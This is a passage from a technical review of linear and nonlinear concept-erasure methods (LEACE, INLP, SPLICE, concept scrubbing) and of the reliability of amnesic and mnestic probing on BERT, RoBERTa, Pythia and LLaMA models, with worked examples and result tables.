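LEACE and projecting out the LDA direction both move every hidden state onto the line through (0.8, 1). The LDA projection moves each state to the nearest point on that line, which leaves the class partly readable. LEACE moves each state parallel to the difference between the class means. This moves the states farther, but it gives both classes the same distribution on the line.

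After LEACE, a frozen reader of x receives 0.8y, which has the same sign as the original x for about 65% of tokens. After mean projection, it receives zero for every token. It identifies the class 50% of the time in either case. Both edits remove the class completely, but mean projection can do more damage if the model also uses x for something else.

Belrose and colleagues give a starker example. The first coordinate and the label are independent, each is −1 or 1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts the label from the second coordinate, leaving it equal to the first, a mean squared change of 1.

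An experimenter who knows every token's label can make an even smaller edit by subtracting the token's class mean and adding the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. In the two-coordinate example, it would make a mean squared change of 1 and leave the variation within each class intact. LEACE needs labels only for fitting and can then edit unlabelled text.

### What an edit discards and what it keeps

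In the example, mean projection and LEACE both discard the direction (1, 0), but mean projection keeps the line through (0, 1) and LEACE keeps the line through (0.8, 1). Whether this difference matters depends on what takes the edited states as input.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the choice between two projections that discard the same directions makes no difference to a linear classifier trained afresh on the edited states. An invertible linear map converts one projection's output into the other's, and the new classifier can absorb that map into its weights. In the example, the classifier can recover y equally well from (0, y) or (0.8y, y). The theorem assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training does not penalize large weights. With a penalty, the two classifiers will generally differ, because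 the same prediction may need larger weights after one edit than after the other.

A frozen reader can't adjust its weights. If its weight vector is θ and the two projections are P₁ and P₂, it gives P₁h and P₂h the same score only when θ·(P₁h − P₂h) is zero. Neither edit uses θ, so nothing in their design makes this likely.

Holstege and colleagues use this freedom to protect a second property while erasing the first. Their method also requires the covariance between the hidden states and the second property's labels to stay the same, and it makes the smallest change that meets both requirements. They called it SPLICE in a June 2025 preprint and SPLINCE in the version published at NeurIPS that year. The covariance must keep both its direction and its size, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the size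 would be a weaker requirement. No edit can erase the first property and preserve this covariance if the two properties covary with the hidden states in the same direction.

They tested it on three frozen Llama models from Meta, with prompts about professions such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score for how strongly stereotype links it to men and a factual score for how strongly its meaning does, so "waiter" and "waitress" differ in the factual score. The edits remove the stereotype score from the last layer, and SPLICE also protects the factual score. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

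| Model | Score | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SAL, or spectral attribute removal, is an orthogonal projection that removes every direction in which the hidden states covary with the labels. With two classes, it is the same as mean projection. All three edits discard the same directions and have almost the same effect on stereotype, but their effects on the factual score differ by a factor of about four or more. An experimenter who used only SAL would conclude that the models' factual knowledge of gender depends heavily on the stereotype direction, while one who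 used SPLICE on either Llama 2 model would conclude that it depends little on that direction.

However, SPLICE changes the models' behaviour, raising the factual effect well above the unedited value in both Llama 2 models and lowering it in Llama 3 8B. Preserving a covariance in the hidden states is evidently not enough to preserve how the model uses them. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when the retained subspace matters, and that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

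The same distinction may explain a pattern in the BERT comparison. For fine part of speech, the frozen prediction layer was about 6 points more accurate after LEACE than after mean projection, but the two methods were within a tenth of a point after Dobrzeniecka and colleagues retrained the layer with gold labels. This explanation is an inference, because the retrained layer also received the labels and the theorem's conditions may not have held.

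### Erasing part of speech at one layer of BERT

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on the base version of BERT with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. They edited one layer at a time, rather than only the last layer, then ran the remaining layers and measured word prediction. As a control, they removed 18 random dimensions.

LEACE lowered the rank of the hidden states by 17, one fewer than the number of tags. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, yet a probe could still identify part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common tag. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, near the top of the network.

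Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, even though linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. They discount the INLP peak because an edit that removes hundreds of dimensions could harm the model for many reasons. The LEACE peak could also arise because an early edit leaves the model more layers in which to recover part of speech.

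### Concept scrubbing: erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer of a model, so that a property erased at one layer can't return in linear form at the next. Belrose and colleagues fit the edits one layer at a time, running the edited states through each layer and fitting the next edit to the output. Fitting every edit to the unedited model and then applying them together could fail, because each edit changes the hidden states that later edits receive. INLP is unsuitable for this because its side effects would accumulate until the model produced gibberish.

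The experiment covered seven models that predict the next token, four of them Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and three from Meta's first LLaMA family, all released in 2023. For each family, Belrose and colleagues fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens of text like the models' training data and evaluated them on another 4.2 million. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. Each edit changed the input to a transformer block, just after the step that normalises the input's scale.

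They compared LEACE with SAL and with a control that removed a random subspace of the same size at every layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. An increase of one bit means the model gives the actual text half as much probability per byte. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
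|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE raises the loss by 1.0 to 2.9 bits, while the random control raises it by less than 0.1 bits. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL raises the loss by 2.5 to 4.1 bits, and they conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

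LEACE may overestimate it too. Three of the four Pythia models do worse after LEACE than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, but a model that had lost only part of speech should still predict "the" more often than "thesaurus". At least some of the drop in performance therefore probably comes from feeding the frozen layers hidden states unlike any they were trained on, and repeating the edit at every layer can compound this effect. The random control does little to rule this out, because removing so few random directions barely changes the hidden states, as with mean projection on BERT.

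The gap between LEACE and SAL also has more than one cause. SAL ignores correlations between coordinates, which is the difference the two-coordinate example isolates. It also has no constant term to restore the mean, so it removes part of the average hidden state and shifts every token's hidden state, whatever its part of speech.

In early runs of LEACE, the edited states at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. LEACE can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1). Exact LEACE can't increase the total variance of the data used to fit it, so the growth presumably came from rounding or from errors in estimating the covariance. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing LEACE with SAL wherever the calculated variance rose. The mixture still erases the property, because both edits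 reduce the differences between class means to zero. Some of the edits behind the LEACE results may therefore be partly SAL.

Part of speech is also a very broad property that bears on almost every word. Belrose and colleagues say that concept scrubbing still needs tests on much narrower properties that measure whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way. A rise in total loss can't show, for instance, whether the scrubbed models put nouns where verbs belong.

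### What nonlinear readers can still use

Linear erasure makes the class means equal, but the classes can still differ in other ways. Suppose one coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero in two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, but a classifier that checks only whether the coordinate's absolute value is large can identify the class 74% of the time.

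A rectified linear unit in a neural network can do this, because it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With this coordinate as input, its average output would be 0.40 for class A and 1.20 for class B. The class means would then differ at the next layer, where a linear probe could detect the property again. Concept scrubbing would remove the property there, but only after the unit had used it.

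A test on biographies shows how the linear guarantee can fall short in practice. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing most of the reduction. LEACE makes the average representation the same for men and women overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

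Kernel methods were an early attempt at nonlinear erasure. A kernel implicitly converts each vector into a large set of nonlinear features, from which a linear edit can remove the property. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022). According to Belrose and colleagues, this and related work found that an eraser fitted with one kernel did not generalise well to others. They conjecture that preventing every nonlinear method from recovering the property, without damaging the rest of the hidden state, is computationally intractable unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the hidden states could hold the property in encrypted form.

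More recent methods train a neural network to do the erasing. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder that turns each hidden state into a new vector z, and a decoder that reconstructs the hidden state from z and the property's value. A penalty on any statistical dependence between z and the property, including nonlinear dependence, pushes the property out of z, while the reconstruction task preserves the other information. If reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the property, no probe of any kind can recover the property from z.

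They compared it with Obliviator, a nonlinear method from 2025, by removing gender from biographies and then training new classifiers for gender and profession. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent at similar levels of erasure. Simai and colleagues report the Obliviator ranges, which cover versions trained with and without profession labels.

| Model | Gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
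|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

About 56% is chance level for gender on BERT, so the erasure is close to complete for the classifiers tested. The proof doesn't cover these trained networks, because they meet its two conditions only approximately. It also assumes that gender is independent of everything else the hidden state encodes, which can't be exactly true of biographies because some professions employ mostly women and others mostly men.

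Nonlinear erasure of this kind is hard to use for amnesic probing. The vector z is not in the coordinates that the model's later layers use, so a frozen model can't run on it. The decoder can convert z back into a hidden state, but it needs a value for the property, so the edit is a counterfactual intervention rather than an erasure. Simai and colleagues did this with toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B by shifting every final-layer state from toxic towards non-toxic, which lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074. Shifting the states along the mean difference lowered the score only to 0.095 when the text stayed about as close to the prompt's topic, but left the text slightly more fluent.

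## Probes that rely on a correlated feature

In biographies, gender correlates with profession, so a probe trained to predict gender may partly rely on profession. If it does, projecting out the probe's direction also removes some information about profession, and a model that uses profession but ignores gender will behave differently. Under amnesic probing, that change would count as evidence that the model uses gender.

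Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a gender probe can rely on profession even when gender is perfectly readable without it.

### A probe can use a feature it doesn't need

Kumar and colleagues' lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe. The hidden state splits cleanly into concept features, which change when the concept changes in the text, and task features, which do not. The concept features alone separate the two concept classes perfectly, so the task features cannot improve the probe's accuracy. The lemma shows that a maximum-margin probe may still give weight to the task features.

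A maximum-margin probe chooses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest points of the two classes. A clean probe uses only the concept features. If the task features also separate the points nearest its boundary by concept class, tilting the boundary slightly towards the task features moves it away from all of those points. It may move closer to other points, but these started farther away, so a small enough tilt still increases the margin. In that case, the clean probe can't be the maximum-margin probe.

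In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the task feature and the second is the concept feature. Concept class A contains the points (0.5, 1) and (−1, 2), and class B contains (−0.5, −1) and (1, −2), all equally common. A probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies all four points correctly, and the nearest points are at distance 1 from its decision boundary. A probe with weights (0.5, 1) also classifies all four correctly, but its nearest points are at distance 1.12. Maximum-margin training produces this second probe, whose direction is 27 degrees away from the concept feature.

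The two labels are uncorrelated in this example because each combination of task and concept occurs equally often. The lemma depends only on how the task feature is arranged among the nearest points. When the concept has a single feature, Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe uses the task features only if they separate those points. The result extends to logistic probes when they approach the maximum-margin direction.

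### What repeated projection does to the hidden state

The following theorem concerns INLP. If the probe gives weight to both concept and task features, its score combines them, and the projection subtracts a multiple of that score from each feature. The edited task features then depend on the concept, and vice versa.

In the four-point example, projecting out (0.5, 1) moves the class A point (0.5, 1) to the origin and the class B point (1, −2) to (1.6, −0.8). Both points have a positive task feature. After the edit, a task classifier that uses only the first coordinate can no longer classify the class A point, but is more confident about the class B point. The edit has made the classifier depend on a concept it previously ignored. Later rounds of INLP can't reverse this, because a projection has no inverse.

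The theorem also covers a probe that gives no weight to the concept features. Projecting out that probe's direction damages the task features and leaves the concept intact. Kumar and colleagues think such a probe is very unlikely when the hidden state has a good concept feature.

In the last part of the theorem, which covers many rounds, each projection shortens the hidden state if the new direction lies outside the span of the earlier ones and the state has some component along it. With enough rounds, INLP can reduce every state to zero. In practice, how close the states get to zero depends on when INLP stops.

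### Erasing a concept that the classifier ignores

To test these predictions without the lemma's assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained each task classifier only on examples with the same concept value, such as sentences without negation, so that it could not learn to use the concept. An edit that removes only the concept should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

For three real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, together with a linear task classifier, and then froze both. For a fourth, synthetic dataset, they represented each sentence as the sum of its words' 100-number embeddings. They then ran INLP with probes for the concept and measured task accuracy after each round.

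They varied the correlation by changing how many examples of each label combination the INLP data contained. They measured it with κ, the share of examples on which the two binary labels agree. κ is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

| Dataset | Task | Concept | Task accuracy after INLP, κ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length | 50% |
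| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence | 50% |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location | Below 60% |

INLP reduced these classifiers' accuracy to nearly the 50% expected from random guessing, although none of them used the concept. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Replacing RoBERTa with BERT gave similar results.

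*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) found the same pattern in a BERT model trained only on texts without an added "!!". The other removal methods the paper tested damaged the task features more as the correlation between the "!!" and the task grew stronger.

On the real datasets, accuracy collapsed except at κ = 0.5, where the task and concept labels are unrelated. There, a probe for the concept started at about 50% accuracy, so the fine-tuned RoBERTa held no concept information that the probe could detect. At higher κ, probe accuracy rose with κ because the task label predicts the concept label. This suggests that accuracy collapsed because the probes relied on task information, which INLP then removed.

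The real datasets therefore test the case Kumar and colleagues had called unlikely, in which the probe has no concept feature to use. An experimenter who trained a probe on balanced labels would have seen that there was nothing to erase. The synthetic text is closer to the lemma's setting, since the task and the concept can each be predicted perfectly from their own features. Accuracy on this text fell to 50% even at κ = 0.5. This may be because, once the concept is gone, further probes can only fit chance patterns in the sample, and 20 or so rounds remove a substantial part of a 100-dimensional space.

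Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues changed sentence length directly in the synthetic text and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. At κ = 0.8, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points when task accuracy first dropped. The original classifier had not used length, so stopping INLP at that point would leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than before.

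On the real datasets, the hidden states became shorter but did not shrink to the predicted length of zero. This is probably because, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, RoBERTa's states contain features unrelated to both the concept and the task.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers use the concept. The random-direction control would probably not prevent this mistake, because when INLP removes only about 20 directions, it can easily do more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The damage would appear specific to the concept, although INLP had damaged the task features.

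### Mean differences tilt too

Correlated labels also affect a mean difference, even though it involves no trained probe. Let the hidden state be (m, p), where m is the task label and p is the concept label. Each is 1 or −1 equally often, and their correlation is 0.6, so they agree on 80% of examples. The average of m is 0.6 when p is 1 and −0.6 when p is −1. The mean difference for the concept is therefore (1.2, 2), although the second coordinate alone identifies the concept perfectly.

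Now take a clean task classifier that reads only the first coordinate. Its margin, the coordinate multiplied by the correct task label, is 1 for every example. Projecting out (1.2, 2) changes the first coordinate to

m' = 0.735m − 0.441p.

Among examples with task label 1, the margin becomes 0.294 for the concept group p = 1 and 1.176 for the group p = −1. For task label −1, the two margins are swapped.

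Every margin is still positive, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But suppose later computation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the edit, the classifier would be wrong on 2.3% of examples in every group. After it, the classifier would be wrong on 28% of examples whose labels agree and 1% of the others. Overall accuracy would fall from about 98% to 78%, and an experimenter might wrongly attribute this drop to the removal of a concept that the classifier never used.

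A maximum-margin probe does better on these data. All four combinations of labels lie at distance 1 from the clean boundary, and the task feature doesn't separate them by concept, so the probe direction is (0, 1). Projecting it out gives (m, 0) and leaves the task classifier unchanged. But a new probe can still predict the concept from m with 80% accuracy. If INLP continues until probe accuracy falls to the baseline, its second round also removes m, leaving only the zero vector.

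No linear edit avoids this conflict. A correct task score averages 0.6 in one concept class and −0.6 in the other, but linear erasure requires every coordinate to have the same average in both. With only two coordinates, every edit that achieves this turns the first coordinate into a multiple of m − 0.6p. The margin is then four times as large when the labels disagree as when they agree, even with SPLICE, which preserves the covariance with the task label.

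| Edit | First coordinate afterwards | Margin if labels agree | Margin if labels disagree | Linear erasure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | 1 | 1 | No |
| Projecting out (0, 1) | m | 1 | 1 | No |
| Mean projection | 0.735m − 0.441p | 0.294 | 1.176 | Yes |
| LEACE | m − 0.6p | 0.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| SPLICE | 1.563m − 0.938p | 0.625 | 2.5 | Yes |

According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, none of the earlier methods that preserved task information by removing a different subspace achieved linear erasure. In this example, they could not have achieved it without affecting the task classifier.

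### Does the critique apply to frozen language models?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, raise two objections to this critique and to related work. They argue that experimenters had demonstrated the problems only for linear concept removal. They also argue that the experiments tested only whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, whereas causal probing tests whether an existing model already uses the property.

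In their main INLP experiments, Kumar and colleagues kept both RoBERTa and the task classifier frozen during removal, so the objection about fine-tuning does not apply to those experiments. In an additional experiment, they retrained the task classifier after each projection. This reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

A stronger version of the objection is that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a narrow classification task before freezing it, using data chosen to hide the concept. A pretrained model that predicts words may encode the concept in a form that is much easier to read, so its probes may depend less on correlated features. The experiments show that INLP can produce false positives, but not how often it does so in pretrained language models.

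The objection about linear removal is fair for the INLP results. But Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which retrains RoBERTa itself to hide the concept from a probe, and found that it could make a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation. They did not test counterfactual interventions, but any edit guided by a probe can inherit the probe's mistakes. In the last example, moving a hidden state along (1.2, 2) to change the concept from −1 to 1 also raises the task coordinate by 1.2.

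Canby and colleagues, citing Kumar and colleagues, guard against the same problem by evaluating each edit with probes trained on data where the two properties are independent. They leave the correlation in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, because experimenters can't always remove it.

### What balancing the labels fixes

Balancing means choosing the probe's training data so that each task label is equally common in every concept class. In the example with correlated labels, balancing changes the mean difference from (1.2, 2) to (0, 2), and projecting out the new direction leaves the task classifier unchanged. The results at κ = 0.5 on the real datasets suggest that balancing can also protect a classifier from INLP.

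Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives more direct evidence from two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained probes and computed mean differences on data in which a target property and a second property agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. He then used text edits meant to change only the second property, and measured the resulting shift in the score as a fraction of the gap between the target classes.

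Another test in Qwen used occupation (surgeon or nurse) as the first property and gender as the second. When the two labels agreed in 90% of training examples, editing gender shifted the occupation score by 0.09 to 0.42 of that gap. These directions were all within 0.01 of the best at ranking the two occupations, so comparing their accuracy could not identify which ones relied on gender. When the training data was balanced, the average shift was within 0.08 of zero.

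A probe can rely on a correlation that is absent from ordinary text. Product reviewers use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews. But when Klein selected reviews so that first-person wording accompanied negative sentiment, sentiment probes relied on it at least as much as on negation, which accompanies negative sentiment even in ordinary reviews.

### What balancing cannot fix

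Balancing was less effective on restaurant reviews, where the target was sentiment about service and the second property was sentiment about food. In Qwen, it reduced the shift from 0.46–0.89 of the gap to 0.02–0.28. These figures are averages in which shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled, so individual scores still moved by larger amounts.

The remaining reliance comes partly from the model itself. Klein found that the directions for service and food had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so projecting out even a perfectly identified service direction would shorten the food direction by 24% to 44%. Klein studied only what the scores respond to and did not project out these directions in a running model, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

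Equal label counts also don't guarantee equal feature values. The four-point example had balanced labels, but its maximum-margin probe still put weight on the task feature. Even the mean difference in that example is (−0.5, 3), because the task feature is larger when the labels disagree.

After a balanced edit, the concept may still be predictable from the task in ordinary text, as it was from (m, 0). A refit check on correlated data would count this as a failure to erase the concept, and further rounds of INLP would remove the task feature. The refit check therefore needs balanced data too, but passing it then supports a claim only about the concept's own features, which is weaker than a claim of linear erasure on ordinary text.

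Balancing also requires labels for the second property, so it can't protect against a correlation with a property that nobody has thought to label. It discards data too. With 10,000 examples and κ = 0.8, the two rarer label combinations have about 1,000 examples each, so a balanced sample contains only about 4,000. If two properties always vary together, as number and verb do in the toy language of Guerner and colleagues, the rarer combinations don't exist and no sample can be balanced.

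## Removing features that an inference task depends on

Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can damage a classifier that never used the erased concept. Accuracy can also hold steady after INLP has apparently removed something the task requires. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues describe such a case in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. They chose a task in which two features determine the right answer, removed those features from RoBERTa models that solve the task fairly well, and found almost no change in accuracy. In one model, even removing the right answer itself lowered accuracy by less than two points.

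### A task with a known answer

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, give this example:

- I did not eat any fruit for breakfast.
- I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast.

The first sentence entails the second. Without the negation the entailment fails, because someone who ate fruit may have eaten an apple.

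Natural logic is a set of rules for inferences like this, where swapping a word or phrase turns one sentence into another. The label depends on two features. The lexical relation is whether the first word is more specific than the second, more general, or unrelated. Context monotonicity is whether the rest of the sentence forms an upward or downward context. In an upward context, such as "I ate some … for breakfast", a true sentence stays true when a more general word replaces a specific one. In a downward context, such as the negated one above, it stays true when a more specific word replaces a general one.

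| Context | First word more specific | First word more general | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| Downward | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |

Neither feature alone is much help in predicting the label. The test set of the 2021 dataset, NLI-XY, has 5,356 pairs. Entailments make up 40.7% of the pairs with upward contexts and 40.3% of those with downward contexts. Always answering "non-entailment" would give 59.5% accuracy, and the best rule that uses only the lexical relation would give 60.2%.

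Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues built the dataset by inserting word pairs into sentence templates, and used separate templates and word pairs for the training, development and test sets. Some of the sentences are odd but still follow the rules. For example, "I did not swim in a person" entails "I did not swim in ...".

### The models and the edit

The 2023 study used five models. Three are versions of RoBERTa-large, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers. The first, roberta-large-mnli, was trained on MNLI, a large general inference dataset, and scores only about 57% on NLI-XY. The second, roberta-large-mnli-help, was trained further on HELP, a dataset meant to balance upward and downward contexts, and scores about 80%. The third, the double-finetuned model, also scores about 80%. It comes from *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues,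 2021), which added the classification of contexts as upward or downward to a model's training. The other two are BERT-base models trained on SNLI, another general inference dataset, and one of them was also trained on HELP.

These models put a special classification token at the start of the input. A small network called the classification head takes that token's final hidden state and outputs the label. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on this hidden state and ran INLP until new probes consistently did no better than always guessing the most common class. They then gave the edited vectors to the frozen head. Because the edit comes after the last layer, it can show only what the head uses, not how earlier layers computed the answer.

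They removed four properties in separate runs: the lexical relation, monotonicity, a composite label with one value for each of the six combinations of the first two, and the entailment label. The table shows the RoBERTa results in percent. The "constant guess" column shows the share of the most common class in the 2021 test set.

| Model | Property removed | Probe before | Probe after | Constant guess | Task before | Task change |
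|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large-mnli-help | Relation | 80.58 | 40.23 | 40.5 | 79.79 | +0.06 |
| | Monotonicity | 87.65 | 41.43 | 50.6 | 79.79 | −0.09 |
| | Composite | 64.48 | 20.53 | 20.6 | 79.79 | +0.32 |
| | Entailment label | 78.05 | 40.56 | 59.5 | 79.79 | −1.57 |
| Double-finetuned | Relation | 62.70 | 26.21 | 40.5 | 80.04 | +0.11 |
| | Monotonicity | 89.79 | 46.51 | 50.6 | 80.19 | 0 |
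| | Composite | 57.64 | 8.08 | 20.6 | 80.08 | −1.67 |
| | Entailment label | 82.80 | 57.86 | 59.5 | 80.19 | −16.53 |
| roberta-large-mnli | Relation | 80.39 | 34.80 | 40.5 | 57.22 | +8.99 |
| | Monotonicity | 75.44 | 47.95 | 50.6 | 57.37 | −0.43 |
| | Composite | 72.35 | 18.84 | 20.6 | 57.24 | −2.27 |
| | Entailment label | 73.60 | 58.29 | 59.5 | 57.37 | +0.10 |

In roberta-large-mnli-help, probe accuracy fell by 40 points for the relation and 46 for monotonicity, while task accuracy changed by less than 0.1 point. Under the rule of amnesic probing, this would mean the model uses neither feature.

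### Which null results are surprising

The result for monotonicity may arise because the model has already combined the two features into an answer by the last layer, and the head needs only that answer. Entailment is about equally common in upward and downward contexts, so an edit can make the average vectors of the two contexts equal without changing the answer. Removing all of the monotonicity information and nothing else at this layer could therefore leave accuracy unchanged, even if the earlier layers depend entirely on monotonicity.

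The same argument does not apply to the composite and entailment labels. Linear erasure of the composite label makes the averages of all six combinations equal. Each entailment label is a group of those combinations, so the averages for the two entailment labels become equal too. Erasing either the composite or the entailment label should therefore remove all linear information about the answer. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues also find the composite result harder to explain than the single-feature results.

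The double-finetuned model is the exception. Removing the entailment label lowered its accuracy to 63.66%, only about four points above always guessing the same label, so the edit removed most of the model's ability to do this task.

The other models are less useful as tests. Removing the relation from roberta-large-mnli did affect its behaviour, but it raised accuracy by nearly nine points, and amnesic probing tests for a drop. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) suggests that this may be because the model answers "entailment" whenever the first word is more specific, whatever the context. That rule would score 60.2%, close to the model's own score.

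The BERT models start at 46% to 51% accuracy, below the score for always answering "non-entailment". Removing the composite from the HELP-trained model raised its accuracy from 45.76% to 59.44%, almost exactly that score, so the apparent improvement may come from the model giving the same answer every time. Even before the removal, probes could barely recover the entailment label from either BERT model.

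### Too few directions?

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues attribute the null results to dimensionality. When a property has only two or three classes, INLP removes few directions from a very large vector, and the rest of the vector may hold the same information. Removing a small number of random directions never changed accuracy. When neither edit has an effect, comparing them gives no evidence about whether the model uses the property, and they argue that it is a mistake to conclude that the model ignores it.

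That warning is sound, but the number of directions removed can't fully explain the result. For a two-class label, removing the mean difference is enough for linear erasure in a space of any size, and mean projection harmed BERT's word prediction by removing as few as 12 directions. Redundant copies of the information are a better explanation, but INLP should keep removing directions as long as a copy is linearly readable, so the surviving information must have been in a form that the probes missed.

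### Keeping only the probe's directions

Since removing a few directions had shown so little, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tried keeping only those few. Their method, mnestic probing, takes the directions that INLP finds and discards everything else:

h' = (h·u₁)u₁ + … + (h·u_k)u_k.

The directions were added round by round, and the head's accuracy was measured each time. Amnesic probing tests whether the head needs these directions, while mnestic probing tests whether they are enough on their own.

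Accuracy rose sharply with the first directions for the entailment label and the composite, and almost as sharply for the relation. Random directions produced a slower, more erratic rise. For monotonicity, the rise was not dramatically faster than with random directions, and Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues decline to conclude that monotonicity matters to the head. This fits the label counts, since a context's monotonicity alone gives almost no information about entailment.

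The relation result needs more caution because the relation alone allows at most 60.2% accuracy. Any rise beyond that must come from other information in the same directions, probably about the answer itself. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues list such correlated features as a limitation of both methods. They also point out that accuracy naturally tends to rise as directions are restored, so a mnestic result is informative only when compared with a control.

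A single random control is not enough, because as few as three random directions sometimes gave the head its original accuracy and sometimes left it far lower. A single set that happened to work well could make the probe's directions look unimportant. Three random directions can be enough to reach that accuracy even if the vector doesn't hold many copies of the answer. If the answer accounts for much of the variation in the vector, most random directions will overlap with it slightly, and even a weak signal may determine which label the head outputs.

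Mnestic probing therefore shows that the probe directions carry information the head can use. It doesn't explain why the head still works without them.

### Shortcuts in the data

A model might solve the task using a cue that correlates with the label but is unrelated to monotonicity or the lexical relation. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues consider this unlikely for the models that do well, because those models' vectors also separate the two features clearly.

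Tests that change the input text support these findings. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) swapped the word pair in a sentence and counted how often the model's answer changed. For roberta-large-mnli-help, the answer changed in 75.4% of swaps that should change it and 27.6% of swaps that should not. For roberta-large-mnli, which lacks the HELP training, the figures were 61.3% and 34.3%. When they changed the context instead, the HELP-trained model was among the most sensitive to changes that affect the label, and roberta-large-mnli was among the least. The HELP-trained model's answers therefore depend on both features, or on something closely correlated with them, but it may also use shortcuts, since its answer changed in more than a quarter of the swaps that should not affect it.

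A shortcut can't explain the result for the entailment label, because the head has to get the answer from the edited vector however the model reached it. In roberta-large-mnli-help, the head still got 78.22% of labels right after the edit, while the last probe got 40.56%. The edited vector therefore still contained information about the label. Either the head can use information that linear probes can't, or the probes failed to detect something linear.

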